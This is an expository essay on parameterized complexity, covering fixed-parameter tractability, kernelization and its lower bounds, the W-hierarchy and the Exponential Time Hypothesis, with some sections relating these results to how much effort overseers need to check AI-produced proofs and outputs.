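# Parameterized Complexity and the Cost of Checking AI Outputs

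## What does it mean for a problem to be easy when a parameter is small?

Parameterized complexity is a branch of computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need. The classical theory expresses these needs as functions of one number, the length of the input. Parameterized complexity adds a second number, the parameter, which describes another feature of the input, such as how many items a solution may contain or how close a network is to being a tree. Rod Downey and Michael Fellows founded the theory in a series of papers in the early 1990s, building on earlier ideas of Fellows and Michael Langston. In *A Parameterized Complexity Tutorial*, Downey (2012) motivates the theory by arguing that in real life people always know something about a problem besides its size.

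### Polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible"

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about an input, such as "is this number composite?" The input size n is the number of symbols needed to write the input (for networks, people usually count the nodes instead). An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on the worst input of size n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. P is the class of decision problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve.

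Cook's *The P versus NP Problem* defines the class NP in terms of checking certificates. A problem is in NP if every input with the answer "yes" has a certificate, a string of polynomial length that a polynomial-time procedure can check, and no input with the answer "no" has one. For example, a nontrivial divisor is a certificate that a number is composite. Finding one may take a long time, but a single division confirms it. For satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true, the certificate is such a setting.

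Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether the two classes are equal is an open question, known as the P versus NP problem. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each posted a proof about an algebraic analogue, VP versus VNP. Both proofs await expert review and neither settles P versus NP itself, according to *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. A satisfying assignment certifies that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows a comparably short way to certify that a formula has no satisfying assignment, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists.

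Treating "polynomial" as "feasible" goes back to Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds in the 1960s. The convention has a good technical basis, because moving from one standard model of a computer to another at most squares or cubes the running time, so the class P hardly depends on the machine. Cook states the convention as a thesis: "A natural problem has a feasible algorithm iff it has a polynomial-time algorithm." He concedes that a program needing n^100 steps could never run even at n = 10, so the thesis depends heavily on the word "natural". He adds that he does not generally count a class with a parameter as natural, which excludes the problems that Downey and Fellows study.

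Even an exponent far below 100 can make an algorithm impractical. An n^10 algorithm counts as easy, but at n = 1,000 it takes 10^30 steps, or about 3×10^13 years at a billion steps a second. At n = 50, an exponential algorithm with 2^n steps would be nearly 90 times as fast, and the polynomial algorithm only becomes faster at n = 59. The polynomial algorithms that people actually use, for shortest paths, matching or linear algebra, mostly have small exponents. The more serious problem is that the class of NP-complete problems includes ones that behave very differently from each other.

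### Two NP-complete problems and a small solution

A graph is a set of n vertices and a set of edges, each joining two vertices. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair is joined by an edge. Given a graph and a number k, deciding whether the graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether it has a clique of k vertices.

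Downey's motivating example for the first comes from computational biology. The vertices are data points, and an edge joins two points that conflict. The task is to remove every conflict by deleting at most 50 points from a data set that may hold 10^12.

Brute force solves both problems by trying every set of k vertices, and there are roughly n^k such sets. Vertex cover has a much better method. The algorithm picks any edge that the cover does not yet touch. Every solution must contain at least one of that edge's endpoints, so the algorithm branches into two cases, one for each endpoint. In each case, it adds the endpoint to the cover, deletes it along with its edges, lowers k by one and repeats on what remains. A branch succeeds when no edges remain and fails when edges remain but k has reached 0.

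A ring of five vertices a, b, c, d, e illustrates the method with k = 2. To cover edge ab, we must choose a or b. If we choose a, edges bc, cd and de remain, and we can choose one more vertex. Choosing b leaves cd and de uncovered, and choosing c leaves de. If we instead start with b, edges cd, de and ea remain. Choosing c then leaves de and ea uncovered, and choosing d leaves ea. All four branches fail, so no two vertices cover every edge. With k = 3, the branch a, c, d succeeds.

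The four failed branches together prove that no cover of size 2 exists, and anyone can check that proof branch by branch. NP-complete problems probably have no short certificates for "no" answers if length is measured against n alone. But when k is small, the search tree for vertex cover is a short certificate that no cover of size k exists.

The tree is at most k levels deep and at most doubles at each level, so it has at most 2^k leaves. For a close variant of the method, Fomin, Lokshtanov and colleagues, in *Parameterized Algorithms*, bound the work at each node by about k·n steps and the total by about 2^k·k·n. Leaving out the minor factor k gives 2^k·n. With n = 10,000 the two approaches compare like this:

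| k | Search tree for vertex cover, 2^k·n | Trying every set for a clique, n^k |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3×10^5 | 10^20 |
| 10 | 10^7 | 10^40 |
| 20 | 10^10 | 10^80 |
| 40 | 10^16 | 10^160 |

At k = 10 and a billion steps a second, the search tree takes a hundredth of a second. The figure of 10^40 overstates the work brute force has to do, since it counts the same ten vertices once for every order in which they can be picked. Counting each set once leaves about 3×10^33 sets, which would take around 10^17 years.

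The same trick does not work for cliques because each step can have too many options. An uncovered edge narrows the next choice to two vertices, at least one of which must be in the cover, but a partial clique may have thousands of common neighbours, any of which might be the one to add. Clique is W[1]-hard, which is the standard evidence that no algorithm can remove k from the exponent.

A parameter is a number k, given with each instance, that measures some feature of the instance other than its total size n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·n^c, where f is any computable function and the exponent c does not depend on k. A problem is in XP if it can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed k, with an exponent that may grow with k, as in n^k. A search-tree algorithm puts vertex cover in FPT, while brute force shows only that clique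 is in XP. For any fixed k, both problems can be solved in polynomial time, so classical complexity theory does not distinguish them.

FPT is strictly smaller than XP, and the proof needs no unproven conjecture. Witteveen (2015) proves this in *Structural Parameterized Complexity* with a problem whose parameter consists of a program and an exponent e. The problem is to decide whether the program accepts an input of length n within n^e steps. An algorithm can run the program and count the steps, which takes polynomial time for each fixed parameter, so the problem is in XP. If the problem were also in FPT, there would be a single exponent c such that it could be solved in about n^c steps for every fixed parameter. But the time hierarchy theorem states that enough extra time always allows a computer to solve more problems. It implies that some program runs in n^(c+1) steps and decides something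 that no algorithm can decide in about n^c steps. So no single exponent works for every value of the parameter, and the problem is not in FPT.

Some problems are not even in XP. Colouring a graph with k colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour is already NP-complete at k = 3, so an XP algorithm for it would prove P = NP, as Fomin and colleagues point out.

### How large can k be?

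FPT places no limit on how fast f can grow, but f determines whether the algorithm is useful. For vertex cover, researchers have reduced f well below 2^k. One easy improvement is to branch on a vertex with at least three neighbours. Either that vertex is in the cover, which uses one of the k choices, or all its neighbours are, which uses at least three. If no such vertex exists, the graph consists of paths and cycles and is easy to solve without branching. The number of branches then satisfies T(k) = T(k−1) + T(k−3), which grows as about 1.466^k.

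More elaborate case distinctions brought the base to 1.2738 in 2010, where it stayed for over a decade. *A faster algorithm for Vertex Cover parameterized by solution size* (Harris and Narayanaswamy, 2022) lowered it to 1.25284. *A Faster Randomized Algorithm for Vertex Cover* (Clinch, Gaspers and colleagues, 2025) set the latest record, 1.25281, with a randomized algorithm whose branching rules were generated by a program. At k = 100, this last improvement reduces the running time by about a quarter of one percent. On graphs where no vertex has more than three neighbours, the same paper lowers the base from 1.14416 to 1.13132, which cuts the running time by roughly a factor of three at k = 100. The base may fall further, but Harris and Narayanaswamy note that, under a standard conjecture about satisfiability, the running time must stay exponential in k.

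Downey and Fellows proposed a rough yardstick called the klam value, which is the largest k for which an algorithm is still practical. For a running time of the form f(k) + n^c, with c at most 3, it is the largest k at which f(k) stays below 10^20. (Any FPT algorithm can take this additive form, though f may grow in the conversion.) Counting only the exponential factor, 2^k gives a klam value of 66, the 2010 algorithm gives 190, and the 2022 algorithm about 204. A running time with f(k) = 2^(2^k) is also FPT, but its klam value is 6. The problem of finding a spanning tree (a tree of edges that connects all the vertices of a graph) with many leaves was already in FPT when its best algorithm had a klam value of 1, and later algorithms raised that to 5, then 16, and eventually 37.

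Klam values can also be too pessimistic, because they rest on worst-case bounds. According to Downey, Langston's team routinely solved vertex cover on biological data with millions of vertices and covers in the thousands, far beyond any klam value for the problem. This was possible partly because preprocessing shrinks an instance to a small core, called a kernel, before the search begins. Real graphs also tend to have many vertices with a lot of neighbours, which keeps the search tree much smaller than its worst-case bound.

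A small parameter can still grow with n. If k is log₂ n, then 2^k equals n, and the simple search tree takes about n^2 steps.

### Choosing the parameter

Vertex cover and clique are more closely related than the table suggests. If k vertices touch every edge of a graph, no edge joins any two of the remaining n−k vertices. Those n−k vertices form a clique in the complement graph, which has edges exactly where the original has none. So finding a cover of k vertices in one graph is the same task as finding a clique of n−k vertices in the other, and the search tree does it quickly when k is small. It doesn't help find a clique of ten vertices among 10,000, because the matching cover would have 9,990.

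The parameter in vertex cover is the size of the solution, but a parameter can also describe the structure of the input. For clique, Fomin and colleagues also use d, the largest number of neighbours that any vertex has. If a vertex belongs to a clique, all the other members are among its neighbours, of which there are at most d. An algorithm can therefore find the clique by trying every subset of each vertex's neighbours. With at most 2^d subsets for each of the n vertices, this takes about 2^d·d^2·n steps. When d = 20 and n = 10,000, that is about 4×10^12 steps, or roughly an hour of computing, compared with 10^40 steps when only k was known.

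A third kind of parameter is the length of the specification, the formal statement of the property to check. For example, a database may hold billions of records while a query fits on one line. Downey remarks that an algorithm that works well only for small formulas with low logical depth might be perfectly acceptable in that setting.

This freedom lets a problem be in FPT without being any easier to solve. If the parameter is n itself, every decidable problem is in FPT. A problem is decidable if some program always answers it correctly after finitely many steps, and f(n) can be that program's worst running time on inputs of size n. The parameter can also give away the answer, as when k is 1 for every yes-instance and 0 for every no-instance, so that all the work lies in finding k. Jörg Flum and Martin Grohe, in their textbook on the subject, prevent this by requiring that k be computable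 from the input in polynomial time. Downey and Fellows allow k to come from outside, as knowledge about the instance that is not apparent from the input alone.

Witteveen looked for a formal condition that would separate natural parameters from contrived ones and found none satisfactory. Each candidate either excluded problems that belong in the theory or let in artificial constructions. In practice the test is empirical. A claim that a problem is easy for small k is useful only if k is small in the instances people meet, f grows slowly enough at those values, and someone knows k or can compute it quickly.

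### Outputs that someone has to check

A computer can check a formal proof in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would find a proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length. Cook, discussing what P = NP would mean, writes that for designing aircraft wings or composing music, the question is to what extent we can find an efficient algorithm for recognizing a good result.

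AI systems have made that question practical, even though no one has proved that P = NP. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in around 88 hours. Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem* reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the result. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but found it very hard to learn anything from the 166-page manuscript. For a polynomial-time algorithm, 166 pages is a tiny input, and the manuscript's length explains little of that difficulty.

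An overseer is a person or trusted program that must decide whether to accept an AI system's output. Whether the output is a proof, software or a plan, the effort needed to decide may depend less on the output's length than on how deep its chain of reasoning runs or how many of its components interact. Is it better to model checking AI outputs as easy when some such parameter is small, or as easy whenever it takes polynomial time?

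## Can a hard instance be shrunk to a small core before it is checked?

Much of a large instance often does not affect the answer. In Downey's example of a data set with 10^12 points, a program never has to delete a point that conflicts with no other, so it can set that point aside before it starts searching. Kernelization is this kind of preprocessing with a guarantee about the result. A kernelization algorithm takes an instance with parameter k and, in polynomial time, outputs an instance of the same problem, called the kernel, that has the same yes-or-no answer and whose size and parameter are at most some function of k.

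The bound on the core's size has to depend on k. *Kernelization* (Fomin, Lokshtanov and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical polynomial-time algorithm that always replaces a graph with an equivalent one that has one vertex fewer. Running it n times would solve vertex cover in polynomial time, so P would equal NP, and similar arguments work for every NP-hard problem. A bound in terms of k avoids this consequence because the algorithm may stop shrinking the instance once it is small relative to k.

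### Buss's kernel for vertex cover

The standard example is Sam Buss's method for vertex cover, which *On Problems Without Polynomial Kernels* calls folklore. If a vertex has more than k neighbours, every cover of size k must contain it, because a cover without it would need all of its neighbours. The algorithm puts the vertex in the cover, deletes it from the graph and lowers k by one, and repeats this until no such vertex is left. Each remaining vertex then touches at most k edges, so k vertices can cover at most k² edges. If more than k² edges remain, the answer is "no". Otherwise the algorithm drops the vertices without edges, and the rest is the kernel.

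Suppose k = 10 and a graph with 10,000 vertices has three with hundreds of neighbours each. All three must be in the cover, which leaves k = 7. The rule now forces in any vertex with eight neighbours, which it did not apply to at k = 10. If there are two of those, k drops to 5. If no remaining vertex has more than five neighbours, the algorithm counts the remaining edges. If there are 26 or more, the answer is "no"; otherwise, those edges are the kernel.

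The worst case at k = 10 is a graph where the rule never applies and 100 edges remain. The search tree for vertex cover then takes on the order of 10^5 steps, compared with 10^7 on the full graph. For Downey's data set with k = 50, at most 2,500 conflicts remain. Anyone who doubts a deletion can check it by counting the deleted vertex's neighbours.

Linear programming gives a kernel with at most 2k vertices. The algorithm assigns each vertex a weight between 0 and 1 so that the two ends of every edge add up to at least 1, and minimizes the total weight. Some optimal assignment uses only the weights 0, ½ and 1, and George Nemhauser and Leslie Trotter proved that some smallest cover contains every vertex of weight 1 and none of weight 0. Only the vertices of weight ½ remain undecided. If the total weight exceeds k, no cover of size k exists. Otherwise, at most 2k vertices have weight ½. At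 k = 10 there are at most 20 such vertices, and a computer can try all 184,756 sets of ten in well under a second. According to Bodlaender and colleagues, a kernel of size 1.36k would imply P = NP, so the 2k bound probably can't be improved much.

### Fixed-parameter tractable means kernelizable

A decidable problem is in FPT exactly when it has a kernel. If it has one, an algorithm can compute the kernel in polynomial time and then run any correct procedure on it, however slow. The kernel's size is bounded by a function of k alone, so the running time of the second step is too, and the total time has the form that FPT requires.

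For the converse, suppose that an algorithm solves the problem in f(k)·n^c steps. The shrinking procedure runs this algorithm on the instance for at most n^(c+1) steps. If the algorithm finishes, the procedure outputs a fixed tiny instance with the same answer. If it does not finish, then f(k)·n^c must be larger than n^(c+1), so n is smaller than f(k). The instance is then already small enough to meet the definition, and the procedure outputs it unchanged.

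This proof is valid, but its procedure is useless for preprocessing. For the search tree, f(k) is about 2^k, which is about 10^15 at k = 50. The data set of 10^12 points is smaller than that, so the procedure may return it whole after 10^24 steps, where Buss's rule would have left 2,500 conflicts. An overseer therefore can't infer whether a short core exists just from knowing that a problem is in FPT. It is more informative to know whether the problem has a polynomial kernel, one whose size is at most a fixed power of k.

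### Why some problems have no polynomial kernel

k-Path is the problem of deciding whether a graph contains a path through k different vertices. It is in FPT, but nobody had found a polynomial kernel for it, and Bodlaender and colleagues explained why one is unlikely to exist.

Their argument begins by combining many graphs into one, without adding any edges between them. The combined graph has a path through k vertices exactly when at least one of the original graphs does, and k stays the same. They call such a procedure a composition (now usually an OR-composition, since it computes the logical "or" of the answers). If k-Path had a kernel of k³ bits, then combining a million graphs of 100 vertices each and asking about paths through 50 vertices would give a kernel of at most 125,000 bits, or one bit for every eight graphs. Yet the kernel's answer would have to be "yes" if any one of those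 graphs had such a path. *Co-nondeterminism in compositions* (2011) also describes the intuition as less than one bit of information per instance.

Compressing many instances of an NP-complete problem in this way is called distillation. Bodlaender and colleagues conjectured that it is impossible, and Fortnow and Santhanam proved this under a standard assumption in *Infeasibility of instance compression and succinct PCPs for NP*. Their proof shows how to use a distillation program to produce certificates.

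Suppose a program takes any list of formulas, each of size n, and outputs a string of at most m bits, where m is polynomial in n and does not depend on the length of the list. The string lies in some fixed set A exactly when at least one formula on the list is satisfiable. If the program is run on every list of m+1 unsatisfiable formulas, all the outputs lie outside A. There are fewer than 2^(m+1) possible outputs, so many lists must share one. By a counting argument, there is some string z such that at least half of all unsatisfiable formulas of size n appear in lists with output z.

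Anyone who knows z can then verify that a given one of these formulas is unsatisfiable. The certificate is a list that contains the formula and on which the program outputs z. Since z is outside A, no formula on the list is satisfiable. Repeating the argument on the formulas not yet covered halves their number each time, so a table of about n strings is enough for all unsatisfiable formulas of size n.

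Unsatisfiable formulas would thus have short certificates, given one polynomial-size table for each n. This consequence, written NP ⊆ coNP/poly, would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse to its third level. The hierarchy is a sequence of classes that starts with P and NP. For a problem in NP, the question is whether some certificate exists. On the next level, the question is whether some choice works against every reply, and each further level adds another alternation. If the hierarchy collapsed to the third level, further alternations would add no power. Most theorists think it does not collapse, but this is unproven, as is P ≠ NP.

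Placing graphs side by side works differently for treewidth, which measures how close a graph is to being a tree. The combined graph has treewidth at most k only if every individual graph does, so the composition computes an "and". Bodlaender and colleagues could rule out a polynomial kernel for computing treewidth only by assuming a separate conjecture. Andrew Drucker removed the need for that conjecture in 2012 by proving that "and"-compression of an NP-complete problem also implies NP ⊆ coNP/poly. *AND-compression of NP-complete problems* (2014) gives a streamlined proof.

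For oversight, "and" may be the more natural case, because a system of independent parts is usually acceptable only if every part is. If judging one part is NP-hard, no efficient program can condense arbitrarily many parts into a summary about the size of one part while preserving the verdict. Bounded context switching, a problem about finding errors in parallel programs, also has no polynomial kernel.

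### How short can an extract be?

Vertex cover has a polynomial kernel, so the question is how small the exponent in the kernel's size can be. Dell and van Melkebeek (2010), in *Satisfiability Allows No Nontrivial Sparsification Unless The Polynomial-Time Hierarchy Collapses*, answered it by studying a conversation between two players. The first player holds the entire input but can only do polynomial-time work. The second is an oracle with unlimited computing power that has not seen the input. They may exchange messages over any number of rounds, and at the end the first player must know the answer. Dell and van Melkebeek count only the bits that the first player sends, not the oracle's replies.

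For a graph with n vertices, the first player can send the whole graph using one bit for each pair of vertices, or about n²/2 bits. Dell and van Melkebeek proved that no protocol for vertex cover lets the first player send only O(n^(2−ε)) bits, for any fixed ε above 0, unless the hierarchy collapses. Since k is at most n in any nontrivial instance, the same result rules out a kernel of O(k^(2−ε)) bits. Translating the graph into an instance of another problem does not avoid this limit, as *Sparsification Upper and Lower Bounds for Graph Problems and Not-All-Equal SAT* (2015) explains. The kernel with 2k vertices takes at most k(2k−1) bits, apart from the value of k, so it has the best possible exponent.

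The proof uses the equivalent problem for cliques and again combines many instances into one. Placing t graphs of s vertices side by side takes s·t vertices, which is too many for a bound this tight, so Dell and van Melkebeek let the graphs share vertices but not edges. A graph with n vertices has about n²/2 places for edges, so only slightly more than s·√t vertices are needed. To keep the overlaps from creating new cliques, the construction uses sets of integers in which no three members are equally spaced. If a protocol used n^c bits with c below 2, then for large t it would use less than one bit per graph, and an extension of Fortnow and Santhanam's argument would apply.

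Suppose a trusted program reads an AI system's entire output and passes an extract to a human expert. The program is the first player and the expert is the second. The lower bound holds even if the second player is all-powerful, so it also holds for the expert. If the case amounts to a vertex cover question with k = 50, the program can replace a graph on 10^12 points with 4,950 bits and the value of k. But in the worst case the number of bits must grow essentially as k², no matter how the program selects them or how many follow-up questions the expert asks.

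Satisfiability instances are harder to shrink. For formulas with n variables and three variables per clause, Dell and van Melkebeek proved the same kind of bound with exponent 3. A list of which clauses occur takes about 1.3 billion bits when n = 1,000, and no general method can improve on the cubic growth. The theorem concerns worst-case growth, so it does not give an exact minimum for 1,000 variables, and particular formulas may compress well. Giving the first player more time does not obviously help. *Why we couldn't prove SETH hardness of the Closest Vector Problem* (2022) extends the bound to a first player who may use randomness and a larger amount of time T. A protocol that sends few bits would then give certificates of unsatisfiability that take roughly time T to check, again with the help of a table.

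This limit depends on the oracle not having seen the input. An AI system that produced the graph and knows a small vertex cover can name its k vertices, and the overseer can check them directly. The limit therefore matters much less when the system under review can supply a certificate itself than when the overseer consults an outsider.

### Many small questions, or an approximate answer

The impossibility results for kernels concern a single small instance, but a Turing kernel can use many. It is a polynomial-time algorithm that can query an oracle any number of times, as long as the size of each query is at most a function of k.

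The problem of finding a clique in a graph where no vertex has more than d neighbours is unlikely to have a polynomial kernel, because placing graphs side by side leaves d unchanged. But an algorithm can still solve it by asking an oracle about each vertex and its neighbours separately. With n = 10,000 and d = 20, that is 10,000 questions about graphs of at most 21 vertices. *Polynomial Turing Kernels for Clique with an Optimal Number of Queries* (2021) gives a general argument that the number of questions cannot fall much, since n^(1−ε) questions of polynomial size would again compress many instances into too little communication. Each reviewer on a team could read a short piece, but the team's total reading would still grow almost in proportion to n.

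For k-Path the pieces are harder to separate, since a long path may run through the whole graph. Jansen (2014), in *Turing Kernelization for Finding Long Paths and Cycles in Restricted Graph Classes*, found polynomial Turing kernels for planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without crossing edges, and for several other classes. His method splits off a piece of the graph, queries the oracle about it and uses the answer to simplify the rest. *Turing Kernelization for Finding Long Paths in Graph Classes* (2017) extended this to much wider families of sparse graphs but left the general case open. Some problems probably have no polynomial Turing kernel. *Planar Disjoint Paths, Treewidth, and Kernels* (2023) gives evidence of this for Planar Disjoint Paths, where the task is to connect k pairs of points in a planar graph by paths that never meet.

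Lossy kernels instead allow a worse answer. *Lossy Kernelization* (2016) defines them for optimization problems. They consist of two polynomial-time procedures, which *Lossy Kernelization for (Implicit) Hitting Set Problems* (2023) calls "reduce" and "lift". Reduce shrinks the instance, and lift turns a solution of the smaller instance into a solution of the original. If the solution of the smaller instance is within a factor c of the best, the lifted solution is within a factor c·α, where α is the loss.

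Connected Vertex Cover, in which the chosen vertices must also be connected to each other, probably has no polynomial kernel, but it has a polynomial lossy one. The same paper proves that finding the longest path has no polynomial lossy kernel for any constant α, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Whether a loss is acceptable depends on what the overseer wants to know. With α = 1.1, an optimal solution of the small instance might lift to a cover of 55 vertices when 50 would be enough. That is probably fine for cleaning data, but it doesn't settle whether a cover of 50 exists.

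### What happens on real data

In the late 1990s Karsten Weihe wanted to find the smallest set of railway stations such that every train stops at one or more of them. This is a case of hitting set, the problem of choosing the fewest elements that meet every set in a collection. Vertex cover is the case where every set has two elements. Weihe used two rules. He dropped station A if every train that stops there also stops at station B, because B is never a worse choice. He dropped a train if its stops include all the stops of another train, because any choice of stations that covers the other train covers it too.

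Bläsius, Fischbeck and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Data Reduction in Public Transportation Networks*, applied these rules to twelve networks until none applied any more. The remaining core ranged from 0.1% to 8.3% of the stations. The German railway network shrank from 514 stations to one, which means the rules alone had solved it. Switzerland's network shrank from 22,535 stations to about 380. St Petersburg had the largest core relative to its network's size, at about 350 of 4,264 stations.

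No kernel theorem predicts this. Hitting set is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of chosen stations, so theorists do not expect it to have a kernel of any size. The shape of the network doesn't explain the result either. Bläsius and colleagues proved that on any connected network without dead ends, the rules can solve the whole instance or remove nothing, depending on the train routes. They then generated artificial instances to look for the cause. The rules worked better when a few stations served far more trains than the rest, but the decisive property was locality, the tendency of stations that share one train to share others as well. Locality can be measured on an instance, like a parameter, but the evidence for its effect is experimental and gives no worst-case guarantee.

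The PACE Challenge, an annual programming contest for parameterized algorithms, used hitting set and the closely related dominating set in 2025. Grobler and Siebertz, in *The PACE 2025 Parameterized Algorithms and Computational Experiments Challenge*, report that solvers had 30 minutes and 16 GB of memory for each of 100 hidden instances per problem. The best solver, UzL, found provably optimal answers to 79 hitting set instances and 81 dominating set instances. It applies four quick reduction rules and passes what remains to a general-purpose optimizer. Two of the four are the rules that Weihe used on trains, according to *Optimization Techniques for Solving the Minimum Red–Blue Separating Set Problem* (2026). That paper reuses UzL to find the fewest words that distinguish human texts from ChatGPT's.

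Size was a poor guide to difficulty in the contest. Many solvers quickly solved instances built from large road maps and social networks. The instances that no solver finished, 15 for hitting set and 14 for dominating set, all came from one artificial family. A program generates these graphs by starting with a regular ring of vertices and rewiring some of the edges at random. Most solvers failed on even fairly small graphs from this family.

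The organizers also had to check the solvers, because their verification program could confirm that a submitted set met every set in the collection, but not that no smaller set did. They let the teams test each other's code and ran every solver on many extra graphs. These tests revealed faults ranging from mishandled comment lines to insufficient numerical precision. The teams fixed most of them, and Grobler and Siebertz disqualified two solvers in the exact tracks for wrong or suboptimal answers.

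## How can we tell that a small parameter does not help?

Nobody has proved that clique lies outside FPT. Such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because if they were equal, clique would have an algorithm that runs in polynomial time regardless of k, which would put it in FPT. Complexity theorists therefore show that an FPT algorithm for one problem would give FPT algorithms for many others, including some for which decades of attempts have found none.

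### Reductions that keep the parameter small

The tool for these comparisons is the parameterized reduction, which turns an instance of one problem with parameter k into an instance of another problem with parameter k′. It must preserve the yes-or-no answer, run in FPT time and keep k′ at or below g(k), for some computable function g. Suppose an algorithm solves the second problem in f(k′)·n^c steps. Running the reduction and then that algorithm solves the first problem. The factor f(k′) is at most f(g(k)), which does not depend on n, so the first problem is in FPT too.

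The classical reduction from independent set to vertex cover fails this test. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them, so the remaining vertices form a vertex cover. The reduction leaves the graph unchanged and changes k to n − k. This is enough to prove NP-completeness, but n − k grows with n, so a fast algorithm for small covers does not help find small independent sets.

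Reducing independent set to clique works better because a graph's independent sets are cliques of the same size in its complement. Since k stays the same, an FPT algorithm for either problem would give one for the other.

### The W-hierarchy

Downey and Fellows used Boolean circuits to rank problems that seem to lie outside FPT. A circuit takes inputs that are true or false and combines them through "and", "or" and "not" gates. Weighted circuit satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a circuit outputs "true" for some setting in which exactly k inputs are true. With n inputs, there are roughly n^k such settings to try.

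A gate is large if it has more than two inputs. The weft of a circuit is the largest number of large gates on any path from an input to the output. The class W[t] contains every problem that has a parameterized reduction to weighted satisfiability for circuits with weft at most t and at most a constant number of gates on any path.

For clique, the circuit has one input per vertex, which is true if the vertex is in the clique. For each pair of vertices without an edge, a few small gates check that at most one of the two inputs is true. One large "and" gate combines these checks. Every path passes through only one large gate, so clique is in W[1].

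A dominating set is a set of vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour in it. The circuit for this problem needs an "or" gate for each vertex, which checks that the vertex or one of its neighbours is true. These gates are large because a vertex may have thousands of neighbours, and a large "and" gate must combine their outputs. The weft is therefore 2, so dominating set is in W[2].

The two problems also differ in how much work it takes to check a proposed solution. Checking a clique of ten vertices means looking up 45 pairs, no matter how large the graph is, but for a dominating set of ten in a graph with 10,000 vertices, the checker has to find a chosen neighbour for each of the other 9,990.

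A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] has a parameterized reduction to it, and W[1]-complete if it also belongs to W[1]. Clique is W[1]-complete, and dominating set is W[2]-complete. FPT is contained in W[1], which is contained in W[2], and so on up the hierarchy. Theorists conjecture that each class is strictly larger than the one before, as *Transversal Rank, Conformality and Enumeration* (2026) notes, but nobody has proved this for any of them.

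### Short computations with many choices

The best intuition for why W[1] should be larger than FPT comes from another W[1]-complete problem, which is to decide whether a given nondeterministic Turing machine accepts within k steps. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, according to a table of rules. In a nondeterministic machine, the table may allow several moves in the same situation, and the machine accepts if some sequence of moves reaches an accepting state.

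The table is part of the input, so the number of possible moves can grow with n. A machine with 1,000 options at every step has 10^30 possible runs of ten steps. The deterministic version is in FPT because the machine has only one option at each step, so an algorithm can simulate the k steps directly.

Clique reduces to the nondeterministic version. The machine writes the names of k vertices on its tape in k steps, using one symbol for each vertex. It then sweeps across the tape and uses its table to check that every pair has an edge. This takes on the order of k² steps however large the graph is, so the new parameter depends only on k.

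An FPT algorithm for clique would thus also tell us whether any short run of an arbitrary nondeterministic program succeeds, without trying most of the runs. The table may have no pattern for an algorithm to exploit, which is why Downey and Fellows found it implausible that such an algorithm exists. (If k limits the number of tape cells instead of the number of steps, the problem appears to be much harder still.)

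For both problems, a "yes" answer is easy to check given the clique or the accepting run. Showing that none exists is harder. For vertex cover, a failed search tree with at most 2^k leaves proves that no cover of size k exists. Clique has no comparable guarantee in resolution, a simple proof system that combines clauses until they contradict each other. Some explicit graphs have no clique of size k, but every resolution proof of this has length at least n^(ck) for some constant c > 0. This result needs no unproven assumption, though stronger proof systems may have shorter proofs.

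### When even k = 3 is hard

W[1]-hard problems can still be manageable for very small k. A graph with 10,000 vertices has about 1.7×10^11 sets of three vertices, and a computer that tests a billion sets a second can check them all for a clique in a few minutes. Graph colouring, however, is NP-complete even with three colours, so keeping the number of colours small does not make it manageable. Researchers call a problem para-NP-hard if it is NP-hard for some constant value of the parameter, and *How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?* (2026) notes that no such problem has an XP algorithm unless P = NP.

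The evidence for this kind of hardness is also stronger, because we need to assume only P ≠ NP. To show that a W[1]-hard problem is not in FPT, we must assume FPT ≠ W[1], which implies P ≠ NP but may not follow from it. Both kinds of hardness apply to a particular parameter, so colouring might still be easy when some other feature of the graph is small.

### How fast must the exponent grow?

Even if FPT ≠ W[1], clique might have an algorithm that takes n^√k steps. At k = 100 the exponent would be 10 instead of 100. To rule out such algorithms, researchers have relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses have at most three variables each. According to the ETH, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) is any function that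 grows more slowly than n, such as n/log n. Two algorithms announced in October 2026 refute the ETH if their proofs are correct. The argument against faster clique algorithms is still useful, because it also works from another assumption that the two new algorithms do not refute.

Standard reductions carry the ETH over from 3-SAT to 3-colouring, so it also implies that no algorithm decides in 2^o(n) steps whether three colours suffice for a graph with n vertices. The lower bound for clique follows from a way of turning 3-colouring into clique:

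1. Split the n vertices into k groups of about n/k vertices each.
2. List every proper colouring of each group, meaning one in which no edge inside the group has the same colour at both ends. A group has at most 3^(n/k) of these.
3. Build a new graph with one node for each colouring on the lists. It has N ≤ k·3^(n/k) nodes.
4. Join two nodes if they come from different groups and no edge between the groups has the same colour at both ends.

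A clique of k nodes in the new graph contains exactly one colouring from each group. Every edge of the original graph lies inside one group or runs between two, so these colourings together form a proper colouring of the whole graph. Conversely, any proper colouring of the whole graph gives such a clique.

For example, let n = 60 and k = 6. Each group has ten vertices and at most 59,049 colourings, so N is at most 354,294. The original graph has 3^60 possible colourings, or about 4×10^28. An algorithm that found cliques in N^√k steps would need about 4×10^13 steps.

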